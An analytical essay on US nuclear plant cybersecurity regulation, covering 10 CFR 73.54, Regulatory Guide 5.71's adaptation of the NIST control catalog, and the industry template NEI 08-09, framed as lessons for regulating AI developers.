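# Control catalogs and performance-based cyber requirements in nuclear regulation, and what they suggest for AI developers

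## What the nuclear cyber rule requires, and the ways a requirement can be written

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects US commercial nuclear power plants. Since 2009 its security regulations have included a cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54 (title 10, section 73.54 of the Code of Federal Regulations). The rule requires every company licensed to run a plant, called a "licensee", to protect the plant's important digital systems from cyber attack. It is short and mainly specifies the result licensees must achieve. Most plants meet it by working through a long list of safeguards, such as locking an account after repeated failed logins. The NRC and the industry adapted this list from a federal catalog. People who write security rules for AI developers now face the same choice between listing safeguards and setting a result, and nuclear plants have more than fifteen years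 of experience combining the two.

Lighting requirements show the difference. Under the NRC's current rule on physical security, a plant must meet a fixed lighting level of 0.2 foot-candles, about two lux. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed to drop the number and require only that the licensee be able to detect and assess intruders at all times, using any technology it chooses. The agency reasoned that modern sensors have a longer range and are more reliable than a guard looking across a dim yard. A third option, which the NRC has not proposed for lighting, is to require the licensee to study its site, decide how it will detect intruders after dark, write the method into a plan, and follow the plan.

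The fixed lighting level is a prescriptive requirement because it dictates which measures to take. The duty to detect intruders is performance-based because it fixes the result and leaves the means to the operator. The duty to study, plan and follow the plan is management-based. That term comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which distinguishes such rules from performance-based ones and from those it calls "technology-based", roughly the prescriptive kind. The paper draws its cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. An earlier working paper (Coglianese and Lazer, 2001) describes how management-based regulation shifts power to the firm, which takes over decisions that the regulator used to make, while the government supplies general guidelines for judging the firm's management.

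Inspectors have to check each kind of requirement differently. They can check lighting in a minute with a light meter, but good lighting doesn't help if nobody is watching the yard. To check whether the plant can detect intruders, someone has to simulate an intrusion, and the result is only as reliable as the simulation is realistic. If the rule requires a plan, inspectors can read it and check whether staff follow it, but still not know whether it would work. Coglianese and Lazer saw this difficulty, noting that "good management" is an ambiguous standard and that regulators who rely on it have to step in at several stages of a firm's work. Requiring a plan makes most sense where sites differ too much for one prescribed measure and nobody can readily measure the result. Cybersecurity at a power plant plausibly meets both conditions.

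### Section 73.54, clause by clause

The rule is titled *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* in the Code of Federal Regulations. It begins with the goal a licensee must meet, which is to provide "high assurance" that its digital systems are adequately protected against cyber attacks, up to and including the "design basis threat", the attacker a plant must be able to defend against.

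Paragraph (a) then sets the scope by function. The licensee must protect systems associated with safety, security (alarms and gates, for instance) and emergency preparedness, including offsite communications. It must also protect support systems whose compromise would harm any of these. It must guard against attacks that would damage the integrity or confidentiality of data or software, deny access to systems or data, or disrupt the operation of systems and equipment. The paragraph sets no minimum severity for any of these harms.

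The rule's scope became the main point of dispute. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to narrow it to equipment that is needed to prevent core damage and sabotage of spent fuel, or whose failure would trigger an emergency shutdown. NEI argued that the existing wording covered hundreds to thousands of devices at a site, including fax machines and hand-held calibration tools, and that most of them could not directly cause a radiological release. The NRC rejected the petition seven years later, in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems* (2021). It reasoned that a device that cannot itself damage the core may still be a path to one that can, and that emergency systems belong in scope because they limit the consequences of sabotage. It had taken the same broad view in 2010, when it extended the rule to equipment on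 the electricity-generating side of a plant that could directly or indirectly affect the nuclear reaction.

The NRC probably had the better argument about scope, since attackers do move from unimportant machines to important ones. But it also conceded that its 2009 cost estimate had been too low, because licensees had classed far more devices as critical than it expected. It attributed this to licensees' caution in carrying out the rule and denied that the wording was at fault. The wording was partly at fault, though, because it has no clear stopping point, and a licensee may be in violation if it leaves out a device it should have included but only spends money if it includes too many.

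The remaining paragraphs turn from the goal to the licensee's duties.

| Paragraph | What the licensee must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| (b) | Analyze its systems, identify the assets that need protection, and run a security program for them within its physical protection program | Process |
| (c)(1) | Apply security controls (specific safeguards) to those assets | A required means, with no particular control named |
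| (c)(2) | Maintain defense in depth, meaning layered protection, so that it can detect, respond to and recover from attacks | A prescribed strategy tied to a result |
| (c)(3), (c)(4) | Mitigate the effects of attacks, and ensure that attacks do not impair the functions of protected assets | Result |
| (d) | Train staff and contractors, manage cyber risks, evaluate changes to assets beforehand, report incidents | Process |
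| (e), (f) | Maintain a cyber security plan fitted to the site, with measures for response and recovery, and written procedures to carry it out | Process |
| (g), (h) | Review the program periodically and keep records | Process |

Most of the rule's text is therefore management-based, with a performance goal at the top. The strongest clause, (c)(4), requires that attacks not impair the functions of protected assets, with no allowance for probability or degree. This is in slight tension with (c)(3), a duty that matters only once an attack has had some effect.

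Operating plants had until November 23, 2009 to submit their plans for approval. Under paragraph (f), a licensee need not send the NRC its procedures or site-specific analysis, but inspectors may examine them at the site. So the agency approves a method for finding the assets that matter, and learns during inspections which assets the licensee found.

### The attacker in the rule

Everything in paragraph (a) depends on the design basis threat, the regulator's description of the attacker a plant must defend against. The plant builds its defenses to match that description and is not required to protect against every conceivable attacker. The idea resembles the "design basis events" of reactor safety, the chosen set of accidents that a plant's safety systems must be able to handle. According to the NRC's answers to common questions, design basis threats have been described in section 73.1 since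 1979, and the agency revises the descriptions as the threat changes.

The public text of section 73.1, *Purpose and scope*, describes an armed attack in detail. The attackers are well trained, possibly by a military, and willing to kill or be killed. They may come as one group or several, through one entry point or many. They may have a knowledgeable insider who passes them information, disables alarms or joins the fighting. They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and they may arrive by land or water. A vehicle bomb, on land or water, may accompany the assault. The only public description of the cyber threat is the last item on the list, "A cyber attack". It doesn't specify the attacker's skill, the time available, any inside help, or whether the intrusion might coincide with a physical assault.

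Even the armed threat is public only in outline. The NRC withholds the guidance that gives the number of attackers and the size of the bombs, because an attacker who knew these figures could plan to exceed them. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the standard is high enough.

The NRC added cyber attack to the threat that licensees must defend against through orders issued after September 11, 2001. An NRC order can impose new duties on existing licensees without a rulemaking. The first, of February 25, 2002, covered interim security measures, and according to an NRC draft guide it identified weaknesses arising from computer networks, including access by modem. The second, of April 29, 2003, revised the design basis threat for operating reactors and required licensees to address further characteristics of cyber attack. In *Design Basis Threat* (2005), the NRC proposed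 to turn the 2003 orders into general regulation. Chairman Klein "fully" supported making cyber attack an explicit element of the threat when he voted on the final version (*Chairman Klein's Comments on SECY-06-0219*), and the NRC (2007) published the final rule in March 2007. Section 73.54 followed two years later. The NRC had first drafted it as a paragraph of the physical security rule, then gave it its own section, partly because guards do not necessarily have the expertise to protect computers.

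An older regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, limits what a plant has to withstand. An applicant for a reactor license need not provide measures for the specific purpose of protecting against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC likewise described the design basis threat as focused on non-state actors. This limit makes sense for bombers or an invading force, since no power company can be expected to fight one. It fits computer intrusion less well, because an operator who finds an intruder in the network can rarely tell, in the hours when it matters, whether a government sent them. Some of the most capable intruders work for governments, and the public rule contains no stated level of assurance against them.

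### What binds a plant

Four kinds of document govern a plant's cybersecurity, and they differ in legal force. The regulation binds every licensee. Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the NRC issued in January 2010, describes one acceptable method of compliance, including the list of controls. The guide is not binding, and the NRC confirmed when it denied the petition that licensees may use other methods. NEI wrote an industry template, NEI 08-09, which the NRC endorsed in 2010 and which is also voluntary. The fourth document is the plan that a licensee writes for its own site.

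Voluntary guidance becomes binding through a licensee's cyber security plan. *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cyber Security Regulatory Framework*, a report that contractors prepared for the NRC in 2014, contains the standard notice that binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licenses and orders. But once the NRC approves a cyber security plan, the plan becomes part of the license. For example, the guide and the template list locking an account after repeated failed logins as a safeguard, but neither document obliges a licensee to do it. Most licensees have in substance copied the list into their plans, because using a list that the regulator has already accepted is the easiest way to get approval. A licensee that does this has promised either to lock accounts or to justify an alternative, and an inspector can hold it to that promise.

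After that, 10 CFR 50.54(p) still lets a licensee change its security plans without prior approval, as long as the change does not make them less effective. But once a plant has adopted the list, it has to justify skipping an entry it thinks is pointless, which it could have ignored before. Adopting the list also doesn't by itself satisfy the regulation, since a licensee with an approved plan can still be in violation for failing to identify a device that needed protection.

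### Whether the rule is performance-based

The NRC calls section 73.54 performance-based, in the 2014 report and again in its 2026 proposal. The agency had settled what it meant by the term well before the rule existed. In March 1999 the Commission's secretary, Vietti-Cook (1999), in *Staff Requirements*, conveyed its approval of a white paper known as SECY-98-144. By that paper's definition, a prescriptive requirement specifies features, actions or elements of a program as the means to an objective, whereas a performance-based one relies on measurable or calculable outcomes and gives the licensee more freedom over the means. A performance-based approach has four attributes:

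1. Parameters exist that someone can measure or calculate in order to monitor performance.
2. Objective criteria exist for assessing that performance, based on risk insights, analysis or past performance.
3. Licensees have flexibility in how they meet the criteria, in ways that encourage and reward better outcomes.
4. Failure to meet a criterion, while undesirable, does not in itself create an immediate safety concern.

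Section 73.54 fits the flexibility criterion best. It names no technical controls, the licensee decides which assets need protection, and the plan must account for conditions at the site. But the rule offers no reward for better results, since a plant that far exceeds its requirements gains nothing under it.

Section 73.54 contains very few measurable parameters. The white paper counts an existing NRC regulation as performance-based that limits leakage from the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor, and engineers can measure that leakage. Section 73.54 has no equivalent measure. The closest would be a count of attacks that impaired a protected function, but the reporting record suggests that such a count would be of little use. According to the NRC, no licensee has ever made a notification under the regulation written for cyber incidents; licensees have used the older channels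 for safety and security events instead. Even a true count of zero could mean that the defenses hold, that no capable attacker has tried, or that an attacker got in unnoticed. Real armed attacks are also rare, so the NRC stages mock assaults to test defenses against them, but section 73.54 does not require an equivalent for networks.

The section also lacks objective criteria. "High assurance" and "adequately protected" are judgments, and the section attaches no number or test to either. The 2026 proposal would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", yet it describes the existing rule as already providing reasonable assurance. If the phrase stood for a measured level of protection, the agency would have to show whether the change lowered that level. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October 2026. gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor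 Designs OK'd* that the NRC finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the same executive order at that time, on a different subject.

It is harder to judge whether the rule allows for tolerable failure. Read literally, the criterion in (c)(4) is that no attack impairs a protected function, so a plant would fail it only when, say, a safety system had already been disrupted, which is the kind of failure the white paper wanted to rule out. Defense in depth makes an earlier criterion possible, because an intruder who reaches one device and gets no further has exposed a weakness without endangering the reactor. A regulator could, for instance, limit how long a test intrusion lasts before the staff detect it, but the rule contains no such criterion. The low-level failures that inspectors did find in the early years were instead mistakes in carrying out a process, because licensees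 had not identified all the assets they should have. The NRC sensibly did not cite these violations where a licensee had made a good-faith effort during the phased introduction of the rule.

In the white paper's example, an inspector concerned with performance asks whether the pump works, while one concerned with process asks whether the maintenance technician was trained. By that distinction, paragraph (d)(1) of section 73.54 is a process requirement, because it requires training. Yet the 2014 report lists cyber awareness training and written procedures among the plan's "performance-based requirements", which stretches the term a long way. The report uses a looser definition, under which performance-based regulation leads to defined results without specific direction on how to obtain them. Section 73.54 meets that part of the definition, but it again falls short on the other part, which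 calls for performance measures that ensure an adequate safety margin.

The NRC's drafting manual, *Guidance for Performance-Based Regulation*, sets out five steps for writing such a rule: define the issue, identify the safety functions, identify the safety margins, select performance parameters and criteria, and formulate the result as an option that managers can compare with others. Section 73.54 identifies the functions thoroughly but states no margin and no parameters. In its white paper, the Commission conceded that objective criteria may not be feasible for some applications, in which case a performance-based approach is not feasible either. By that test, the accurate label for section 73.54 would be a management-based rule with a performance objective.

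The white paper does allow the measurable parameters to be in license conditions, including guidance that a licensee has adopted, instead of in the regulation. A cyber security plan could therefore have supplied what the rule lacks, such as a detection time or a required result against a simulated intruder. Most plans adopted a list of controls instead. An inspector can check that each control is in place, but these checks do not establish whether the controls would stop an attacker.

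## Regulatory Guide 5.71: a federal control catalog adapted for reactors

The list that most plants adopted comes from Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal computer systems. FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, uses the same catalog. Private companies own most nuclear plants, however, and much of the equipment that needs protection there runs pumps, valves and alarms. The NRC adapted the catalog to these conditions in Regulatory Guide 5.71, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010).

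### The catalog and its high baseline

The NRC worked from the catalog's third revision, which NIST completed in August 2009. It contains more than 100 controls in 18 families, among them access control, incident response, and physical and environmental protection. The controls also fall into technical, operational, and management classes. Hardware or software automatically carries out technical controls, such as account lockout. People carry out operational controls, such as checking a technician's laptop for malicious code before it connects to plant equipment. Management controls cover areas such as purchasing and risk assessment.

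A typical control has a core requirement, blanks that the organization fills in, and "enhancements" that add requirements. For example, the control on malicious code requires an organization to run protective software on its machines and where data enters and leaves its network, with a blank for how often to scan the machines. One enhancement adds automatic updates.

An agency needs only some of the controls, which it selects through a companion procedure, NIST's Risk Management Framework. It first rates each system low, moderate or high by the harm an attack could do. Each rating has a baseline set of controls, which the agency adjusts to its own risks and conditions. Once the controls are in place, the agency checks that they work, a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and staff keep monitoring the system.

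The NRC left out the rating. It started from the high baseline for every "critical digital asset", meaning any device or system that the cyber rule requires a plant to protect, on the premise that an attack on any of them might seriously endanger the public. That premise is doubtful for a fax machine in an emergency office, and using the high baseline throughout made the rule's broad scope more expensive. The current guide has 147 controls, according to the agency's Office of the Inspector General (NRC OIG, 2026). A plant with 1,000 critical digital assets would therefore have 147,000 combinations of asset and control to address, although many controls, such as a training policy, cover the whole site.

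The NRC had good reasons to start from an existing catalog. Until then, plants had relied on an interim industry guide, which the NRC accepted in 2005, before it had proposed any comprehensive cyber rule. NIST's controls had been through peer review and industry comment, and the NRC considered both the controls and the threats they addressed well understood. Politics may also have played a part. Dale Peterson (2010), a specialist in control-system security, saw the choice as acknowledging a growing sentiment in Congress and elsewhere in government that critical infrastructure should be protected at least as well as federal networks. The NRC could instead have followed the standards that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes for the power grid.

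### How the NRC sorted the controls

Specialists in digital controls and plant operations, from the NRC, the nuclear industry and other private firms, went through the high baseline one control at a time. They sorted the controls four ways:

- **Usable with little or no change.** Account lockout after failed logins went into the guide under almost the same name.
- **Already covered by another nuclear rule or commitment.** A plant must vet everyone who has unescorted access under 10 CFR 73.56, so the guide needed no separate counterpart to NIST's control on screening staff.
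- **In need of change.** Automatic updates of antivirus software became updates that an authorized person assesses and starts.
- **Not applicable.** Agencies must align their systems with a government-wide design called the Federal Enterprise Architecture, which the NRC has no authority to impose on a power company.

Appendix A of the guide is a template for a plant's cyber security plan. Appendix B contains the technical controls, and Appendix C contains the operational and management controls.

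The contractors' report of 2014, the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cyber Security Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Power Reactors*, also known as NUREG/CR-7141, maps the two lists onto each other. Counting its entries gives these totals:

| Relation between the lists | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NIST control fully matched | 148 | Account lockout after failed logins |
| NIST control partly matched | 8 | Protection against malicious code, without automatic updates |
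| NIST control with no NRC counterpart | 22 | Remote access |
| NRC control with no counterpart in the NIST baseline | 23 | Safeguards for devices that cannot ask a user to log in |

The mapping covers 177 NIST controls, counting emergency power shutoff only once although it appears as both fully and partly matched. The NRC fully matched about five in six of them. This supports Peterson's first impression, formed without an exhaustive comparison, that the guide was basically the NIST catalog with some extra words and minor modifications.

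The label "fully matched" is a little generous, though. Thirteen of the 148 controls, including those on emergency lighting and fire protection, have no counterpart in Appendices B and C and are matched only by other nuclear regulations. Another six rely on commitments in the cyber security plan. The fire rules may well protect a computer room as thoroughly as NIST's control would, but they were written to deal with fires, not attackers. For emergency shutoff, the contractors conceded that the regulations mainly address reactor safety systems and that nothing requires a plant to protect every shutoff point from unauthorized use. The categories also overlap. A control on anticipating equipment failures is listed as unique to the NRC, yet it is also the only match for NIST's control on timely maintenance.

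The partly matched controls show how the NRC adapted a catalog written for information systems to reactors. NIST favors automation because an agency can't patch thousands of computers by hand. In a plant, however, an unplanned change to a working control system is itself a hazard, so the NRC did not require automated patching, automated maintenance records or automatic antivirus updates. It also left out NIST's requirement to restore a failed system from a clean copy within a set time, since restarting safety equipment can require approval from senior management and, in some cases, from the NRC. It did not adopt one method of verifying users with digital certificates because key staff might have trouble logging in during an emergency.

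The NRC's version is stricter in other respects. Its control on malicious code specifies weekly scans, where NIST leaves the frequency blank, and calls for products from more than one vendor. It also requires plants to disable USB ports and other media interfaces that a device doesn't need.

Many of the 22 NIST controls without a counterpart dealt with federal agencies' internal administration. The NRC cited "regulatory constraints" for leaving out six of them, including privacy assessments under White House budget-office policy and the planning forms that agencies use to fund security. A few would have interfered with operations. For instance, NIST's high baseline requires ending idle network sessions, but a plant keeps sessions open for long periods to monitor its safety systems.

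The NRC dropped other controls because it did not want plants to engage in the activities those controls make safer. NIST's remote access control sets conditions for connecting from outside, whereas the guide prohibits remote access to the most protected devices. The NRC also omitted the limit on simultaneous sessions by one user because it considered such sessions an unacceptable risk. That omission is harder to defend because the mapping cites no control that bans simultaneous sessions.

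Eight of the 23 controls unique to the NRC were older NIST controls that the NRC kept after they dropped out of the high baseline. One of these calls for diverse hardware and software, so that a single flaw does not expose everything. Several of the rest address problems common in industrial equipment. For example, if a device cannot identify its users, the plant must limit access another way and still be able to trace actions to individuals. Another control covers proprietary communication protocols, which can hide an attack from staff who don't know how the protocols work.

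The most important protection in the guide is probably its network design. The guide describes an acceptable design with five concentric security levels. Devices for safety and security functions sit at Level 4, the innermost. Data may flow outward from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back, and no device at a lower level may start a connection to a higher one. Hardware called a data diode can enforce the one-way flow physically. Where feasible, though, the NRC preferred that a critical device have no digital connection to anything else. The design also makes some of the NIST catalog irrelevant, such as spam protection for a device that has no e-mail and accepts no incoming connections.

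### No allowance for likelihood or accepted risk

Federal agencies judge cyber risk by the harm an attack would do and the likelihood that it will happen. An agency can lower a risk by reducing either one, and it can leave a risk alone if both are small. A nuclear licensee cannot leave a risk alone on this basis because, according to the NRC's 2014 report, neither the regulations nor the guidance lets it consider the likelihood of a cyber event when it determines the risks at its plant.

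This follows from the design basis threat, because the NRC has already decided which attackers a plant must be ready for at all times. A licensee that reasoned "nobody is likely to attack us this way" would be second-guessing the regulator's decision. There are good reasons to leave that decision to the regulator. Attackers choose where to strike, so neglecting a route makes an attack on it more likely, and there are too few attacks on reactors to estimate a frequency. The licensee also has a reason to underestimate the likelihood of an attack, because it pays for the defenses.

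The arrangement works less well for cyber attacks than for armed assaults. A plant knows which armed assaults it need not defend against because the description of the attacker has limits, but the public description of the cyber threat has none. Unless the NRC's secret orders of 2002 and 2003 limit the attacker's skill and time, a licensee has no basis for calling any route too improbable to matter. It then has to treat an exotic attack on a supplier's chip as seriously as an infected USB stick. In 2013 the NRC endorsed industry guidance that lets plants vary protection according to the harm a compromised device could cause. This eases some of the burden, but protection still doesn't depend on how likely an attack is.

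The NRC also removed the federal method's last resort, which lets a senior agency official authorize a system after deciding that the agency can live with its remaining weaknesses. A plant manager can't do this. The one exception is an emergency, when a qualified senior leader may suspend a security measure if public health and safety immediately require it. The grid standards were less strict than the NRC's guidance, which never allowed exceptions to a company's own security policy. The version of the standards that the contractors compared with the guide did allow them, under a provision that NERC's trustees voted to retire in 2013.

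This strictness has a drawback, because some weaknesses are expensive to fix and barely matter. An official who can accept such a weakness in writing at least leaves an honest record of it. Without that option, a manager must pay for the fix or argue that the weakness doesn't exist.

### "Eliminated or mitigated"

Section C.3.3 of the guide tells a licensee how to apply the list. For the operational and management controls in Appendix C, the accepted method is simply to implement all of them as described. For each technical control in Appendix B, there are three options:

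1. Implement the control.
2. If that is not possible, use an alternative that eliminates the attack vectors the control addresses. An attack vector is a route by which an attacker can reach a system, such as a network link or a USB stick. The licensee must document its reasons and analyze the routes and steps open to an attacker, to confirm that the alternative protects at least as well as the listed control.
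3. Show by a similar analysis that the attack vector does not exist for the device, which makes the control unnecessary.

A licensee should not apply a control if it would harm a safety, security or emergency function, for instance by slowing a system's response. It must instead address the weakness another way, so that any remaining vulnerability is "eliminated or mitigated". The guide uses the phrase for this particular case, but the NRC's 2014 report treats it as a general standard: the attack vectors associated with a control must be eliminated or mitigated, whatever the licensee does about the control itself.

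For example, the guide requires a plant to protect the confidentiality of data that its critical devices transmit, but some devices cannot encrypt it. The plant may then lock up the device, record who enters the area, use guard rounds or tamper seals to detect interference, and admit only qualified people who have passed the nuclear vetting process. These measures are acceptable in place of encryption because they protect against the same eavesdropping.

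The phrase therefore adds a test of results to a list of methods. A plant can replace almost any technical control, but installing every control is not necessarily enough. The licensee must afterwards analyze the controls' effectiveness and scan for vulnerabilities, and may have to add measures from outside the list if it finds a gap. Since nobody at the plant may accept the remaining risk, the list is stricter overall than the federal baseline it came from.

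How strict section C.3.3 is in practice depends on the word "mitigated". Eliminating an attack vector is a demanding standard that an inspector can apply with some confidence, but mitigating one could mean almost anything from nearly closing the route to making it slightly less convenient, and the section sets no threshold. Requiring an alternative to protect as well as the listed control helps only in part, because if the listed control would not stop a capable attacker, an equally weak alternative still passes.

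The burden of proof also favors installing the listed controls. A licensee that uses an alternative must produce an analysis of attack routes, even where the alternative is plainly better, while one that installs the control as written does not. A cautious licensee with hundreds of devices will usually install the control. Licensees that do use alternatives must justify them on paper, and their analysis can include only the attack routes that the analysts thought of. The guide does include some real testing, such as a control that requires competent staff to test the plant's intrusion monitoring tools at random. But section C.3.3 does not call for a mock intrusion to show whether an attacker could get past all the controls together.

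### Revision 1

The NRC's list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, shows that a 2015 review marked the guide for its first revision. A draft followed in August 2018, and the final version in February 2023. Until then, the approved guide was still the 2010 version, although attack methods and NIST's catalog had both changed.

The NRC's draft, *Proposed Revision 1 to Regulatory Guide 5.71* (2018), moved from the third to the fourth revision of the NIST catalog. It also added guidance for equipment on the electricity-generating side of a plant, which licensees had already updated their plans to cover. The final version, announced in the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), added references to industry guidance on critical digital assets.

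The NRC described most of the other changes as clarifications. It explained layered defense more clearly and settled questions that had come up in inspections. It also drew on cyber attacks in the United States and abroad, and on newer advice from NIST and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The guide kept its basic method, a long list of controls adapted from the federal catalog.

### Draft Revision 2 and the 19 percent cut

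On June 23, 2026, the NRC released a draft second revision of the guide, DG-5085, in *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), a package that accompanied its proposal to modernize security requirements. The NRC expects the revision to cut about 19 percent of the controls by "focusing on safety and security over general cybersecurity hygiene". If the cut applies to the 147 controls that the Inspector General counted, about 119 would remain.

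The NRC attributes the changes to operating experience and to its aim of reducing regulatory burden, as a 2025 executive order requires. The rule proposal does not name the controls, and "hygiene" has no fixed meaning. The most likely candidates are controls that protect information more than equipment. For instance, the guide requires automatic marking of sensitive printouts, which does little to keep a reactor safe. This is an inference from the NRC's stated reason, however, and the NRC could also cut routine measures that obstruct an attacker.

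Whether the change is wise depends on which kind of control it removes. Routine measures such as removing unused accounts and insecure protocols block the early steps of many intrusions, before the attacker gets near important systems. The NRC used this reasoning when it rejected NEI's petition to narrow the rule. The argument is weaker for devices behind a one-way connection, which an intruder in the office network cannot reach directly, but it still applies to the portable media and maintenance laptops that technicians carry past that connection.

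The draft would also let licensees take credit for good cybersecurity practices they already use but the guide does not list. This could correct the bias toward listed controls, if a plant with a better method no longer has to install the standard control as well. The NRC did not explain in the proposal what a plant would have to show to earn the credit. Under the 2010 text, an alternative must protect at least as well as the control it replaces. If the new version keeps that condition, the credit will mainly save paperwork, but without it a plant could substitute a familiar practice for a stronger control.

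Revision 2 does not appear to be final. Public comments were due by July 27, 2026, and Revision 1 apparently remains in force. Even a final version would not by itself shorten any plant's list of controls, because each licensee would have to amend its own approved plan. A licensee could drop the 28 or so controls without the NRC's prior approval only if they had contributed nothing to security.

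## NEI 08-09: the industry template compared with the NRC's guide

The NRC published its guide in January 2010, about two months after operating plants had to submit their cyber security plans. By then the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the trade association that later petitioned to narrow the rule, had drafted its own template for those plans. The NRC accepted the sixth revision, *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010), known as NEI 08-09. Twenty of its 22 named contributors worked for power companies such as Exelon and Duke Energy, and the other two for NEI. So the companies that would have to follow the plan largely wrote it, with input from the NRC, which would judge it.

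### From NEI 04-04 to Revision 6

NEI's first cyber guidance followed the NRC's 2002 security order. In October 2004 the NRC and its contractor, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, produced a method for plants to assess the risk to their critical systems, with help from people in the industry. Three years later the NRC was still withholding the important details from the public (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007). NEI drew on the method to write a full security program, NEI 04-04, and the NRC accepted the program's first revision in December 2005. The industry treated the program as binding, and every operating US reactor adopted it.

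That acceptance did not carry over to section 73.54, so the industry needed a new template for the plans the rule required. NEI submitted the replacement, Revision 3 of NEI 08-09, on September 15, 2009, just over two months before the plans were due (Jack Roe of NEI, 2010, *Industry Supplemental Responses to NRC Draft RAIs on NEI 08-09*). In January 2010 NEI issued Revision 5, which was virtually identical but no longer had security markings. Meanwhile, NEI changed the template in response to NRC questions, for instance by telling plants how much detail to give about their network design. Revision 6 came out in April.

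### The terms of acceptance

On May 5, 2010, the NRC told NEI that licensees could use the template to prepare an acceptable plan, except for its definition of "cyber attack". The NRC describes this exception in *Cooper Nuclear Station* (2011), its evaluation of a Nebraska plant's plan. Revision 6 defined a cyber attack as an event in which an adversary appears to have carried out, attempted or credibly threatened "malicious exploitation" of a safety, security or emergency preparedness function. The problem is probably the word "function", because an intruder who has taken over a device but has not yet interfered with what the plant uses it for has arguably not exploited a function. The definition affects reporting because, under the template, a plant decides whether to report an event to the NRC by asking whether it suspects a cyber attack. The NRC approved a replacement definition on June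 7, and Cooper adopted it.

After accepting the template, the NRC also concluded that its section on records did not fully comply with the rule, so a plant that had copied the template word for word would have fallen short of the regulation. Revision 6 let plants discard audit records, such as operating-system and network logs, after 12 months. In February 2011 NEI proposed new wording that would require plants to keep superseded portions of records for at least three years and all other records until the license ends.

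Plants otherwise had little reason to depart from the text. NEI advised them to fill in the bracketed blanks and avoid changing the rest. The licensee at Seabrook, a plant in New Hampshire, had added a clarification about which emergency functions its plan covered but withdrew it in June 2011, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Seabrook Station, Unit No. 1* (2011). The Cooper evaluation reviews the plan under 22 headings and usually finds the text comparable to the NRC's guide "without deviation". It does not assess the controls on any particular device.

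The most informative part of the Cooper evaluation may be the schedule. Plants could not put the whole list into effect at once, so NEI proposed interim milestones, and the NRC had no technical objection. After forming a team and identifying its critical devices, a plant would:

- install a one-way device between less and more protected equipment;
- control portable media and mobile devices;
- have staff look for obvious tampering with computers on their existing rounds;
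- apply the controls to devices that could affect the equipment a saboteur would target, and begin monitoring them.

The NRC approved this sequence because the early steps gave more protection against radiological sabotage. The only control the schedule singles out by name covers portable media and mobile devices. The list itself does not rank the controls this way. The NRC also refused to let Cooper treat the milestone dates as commitments it could change on its own.

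### The two documents side by side

Appendix A of NEI 08-09 is the plan, Appendix B is a glossary, and NEI deleted Appendix C. Appendix D lists 70 technical controls in five groups, covering access, audit records, communications, user identification, and "hardening", which means removing or locking down what a device doesn't need. Appendix E lists the operational and management controls in 12 groups, from handling storage media to training and purchasing. It has 68 controls if each of its two undivided groups counts as one control.

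The glossary probably contributed to the later dispute over the rule's scope. Its definition of a critical digital asset includes anything that provides "a pathway to" a critical system. NEI complained in 2014 that plants had to protect hundreds or thousands of devices, which was partly a result of its own definition.

| | NRC's guide | NEI 08-09, Revision 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan text | Appendix A | Appendix A |
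| Technical controls | Appendix B | Appendix D |
| Operational and management controls | Appendix C | Appendix E |
| Number of controls | 147 in the current guide, by the Inspector General's count | 138 |
| NIST catalog used | Third revision, later the fourth | Second revision |
| Wording | Guidance on an acceptable method, with a plan template attached | A plan in the present tense, with blanks for the site's details |
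| Set frequencies | Fixed intervals for some tasks, such as weekly scans for malicious code | Fixed intervals for some tasks, with a 25 percent margin and listed grounds for changing them |
| Defensive architecture | Five levels; data flows only outward from Level 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2 | The site describes its own; the examples have four levels |
| Room for substitutes | Technical controls, where the listed control is not possible | Any control, without first showing that the listed one is impossible |
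| Analysis behind a substitute | The routes and steps open to an attacker | The device and the alternative measure |

The two documents letter their appendices differently, but many of their controls correspond one to one. For example, the template's D.2.5, on audit logging failures, matches the guide's B.2.5. The NRC described the documents as having essentially the same general approach and the same set of controls. The template lists 138 controls and the guide 147, but this is not good evidence that the template is more lenient, since a single heading can cover one duty or many.

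The defensive architecture differs in substance. The NRC's design allows only one-way traffic at both inner boundaries. One of NEI's examples puts a one-way device between Levels 2 and 3 but only a firewall with intrusion detection between Levels 3 and 4. A firewall can pass traffic in both directions, so an intruder who had reached Level 3 might be able to get through to the safety equipment in Level 4. However, Appendix E contradicts this example by barring information from flowing through such a boundary device to a more secure level.

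The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Addendum 1 to NEI 08-09, Revision 6 Dated April 2010* (2017) proposed to resolve the contradiction by allowing two-way traffic, on the grounds that at some plants the computer that collects plant data has to exchange messages with safety devices. The addendum also exempted guards' phones and radios, because guards cannot talk to the local police over a one-way link. That exemption is plainly sensible. Allowing two-way traffic with safety devices, however, relies on the one-way device further out and removes a layer of protection against anything technicians carry past it.

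The template and the NRC's guide differ less in the frequencies they set. Under the template, a plant must review the accounts on a critical device at least every 31 days, but a review within 1.25 times that interval, or nearly 39 days, still meets the requirement. NEI added that plants should not use this margin repeatedly for convenience. The NRC did not count the margin as a deviation from its guide. A plant can also set a different interval if it documents a basis. The template lists nine kinds of acceptable basis, ranging from NRC orders, which are authoritative, to "benchmarking", which could mean little more than that other plants do the same.

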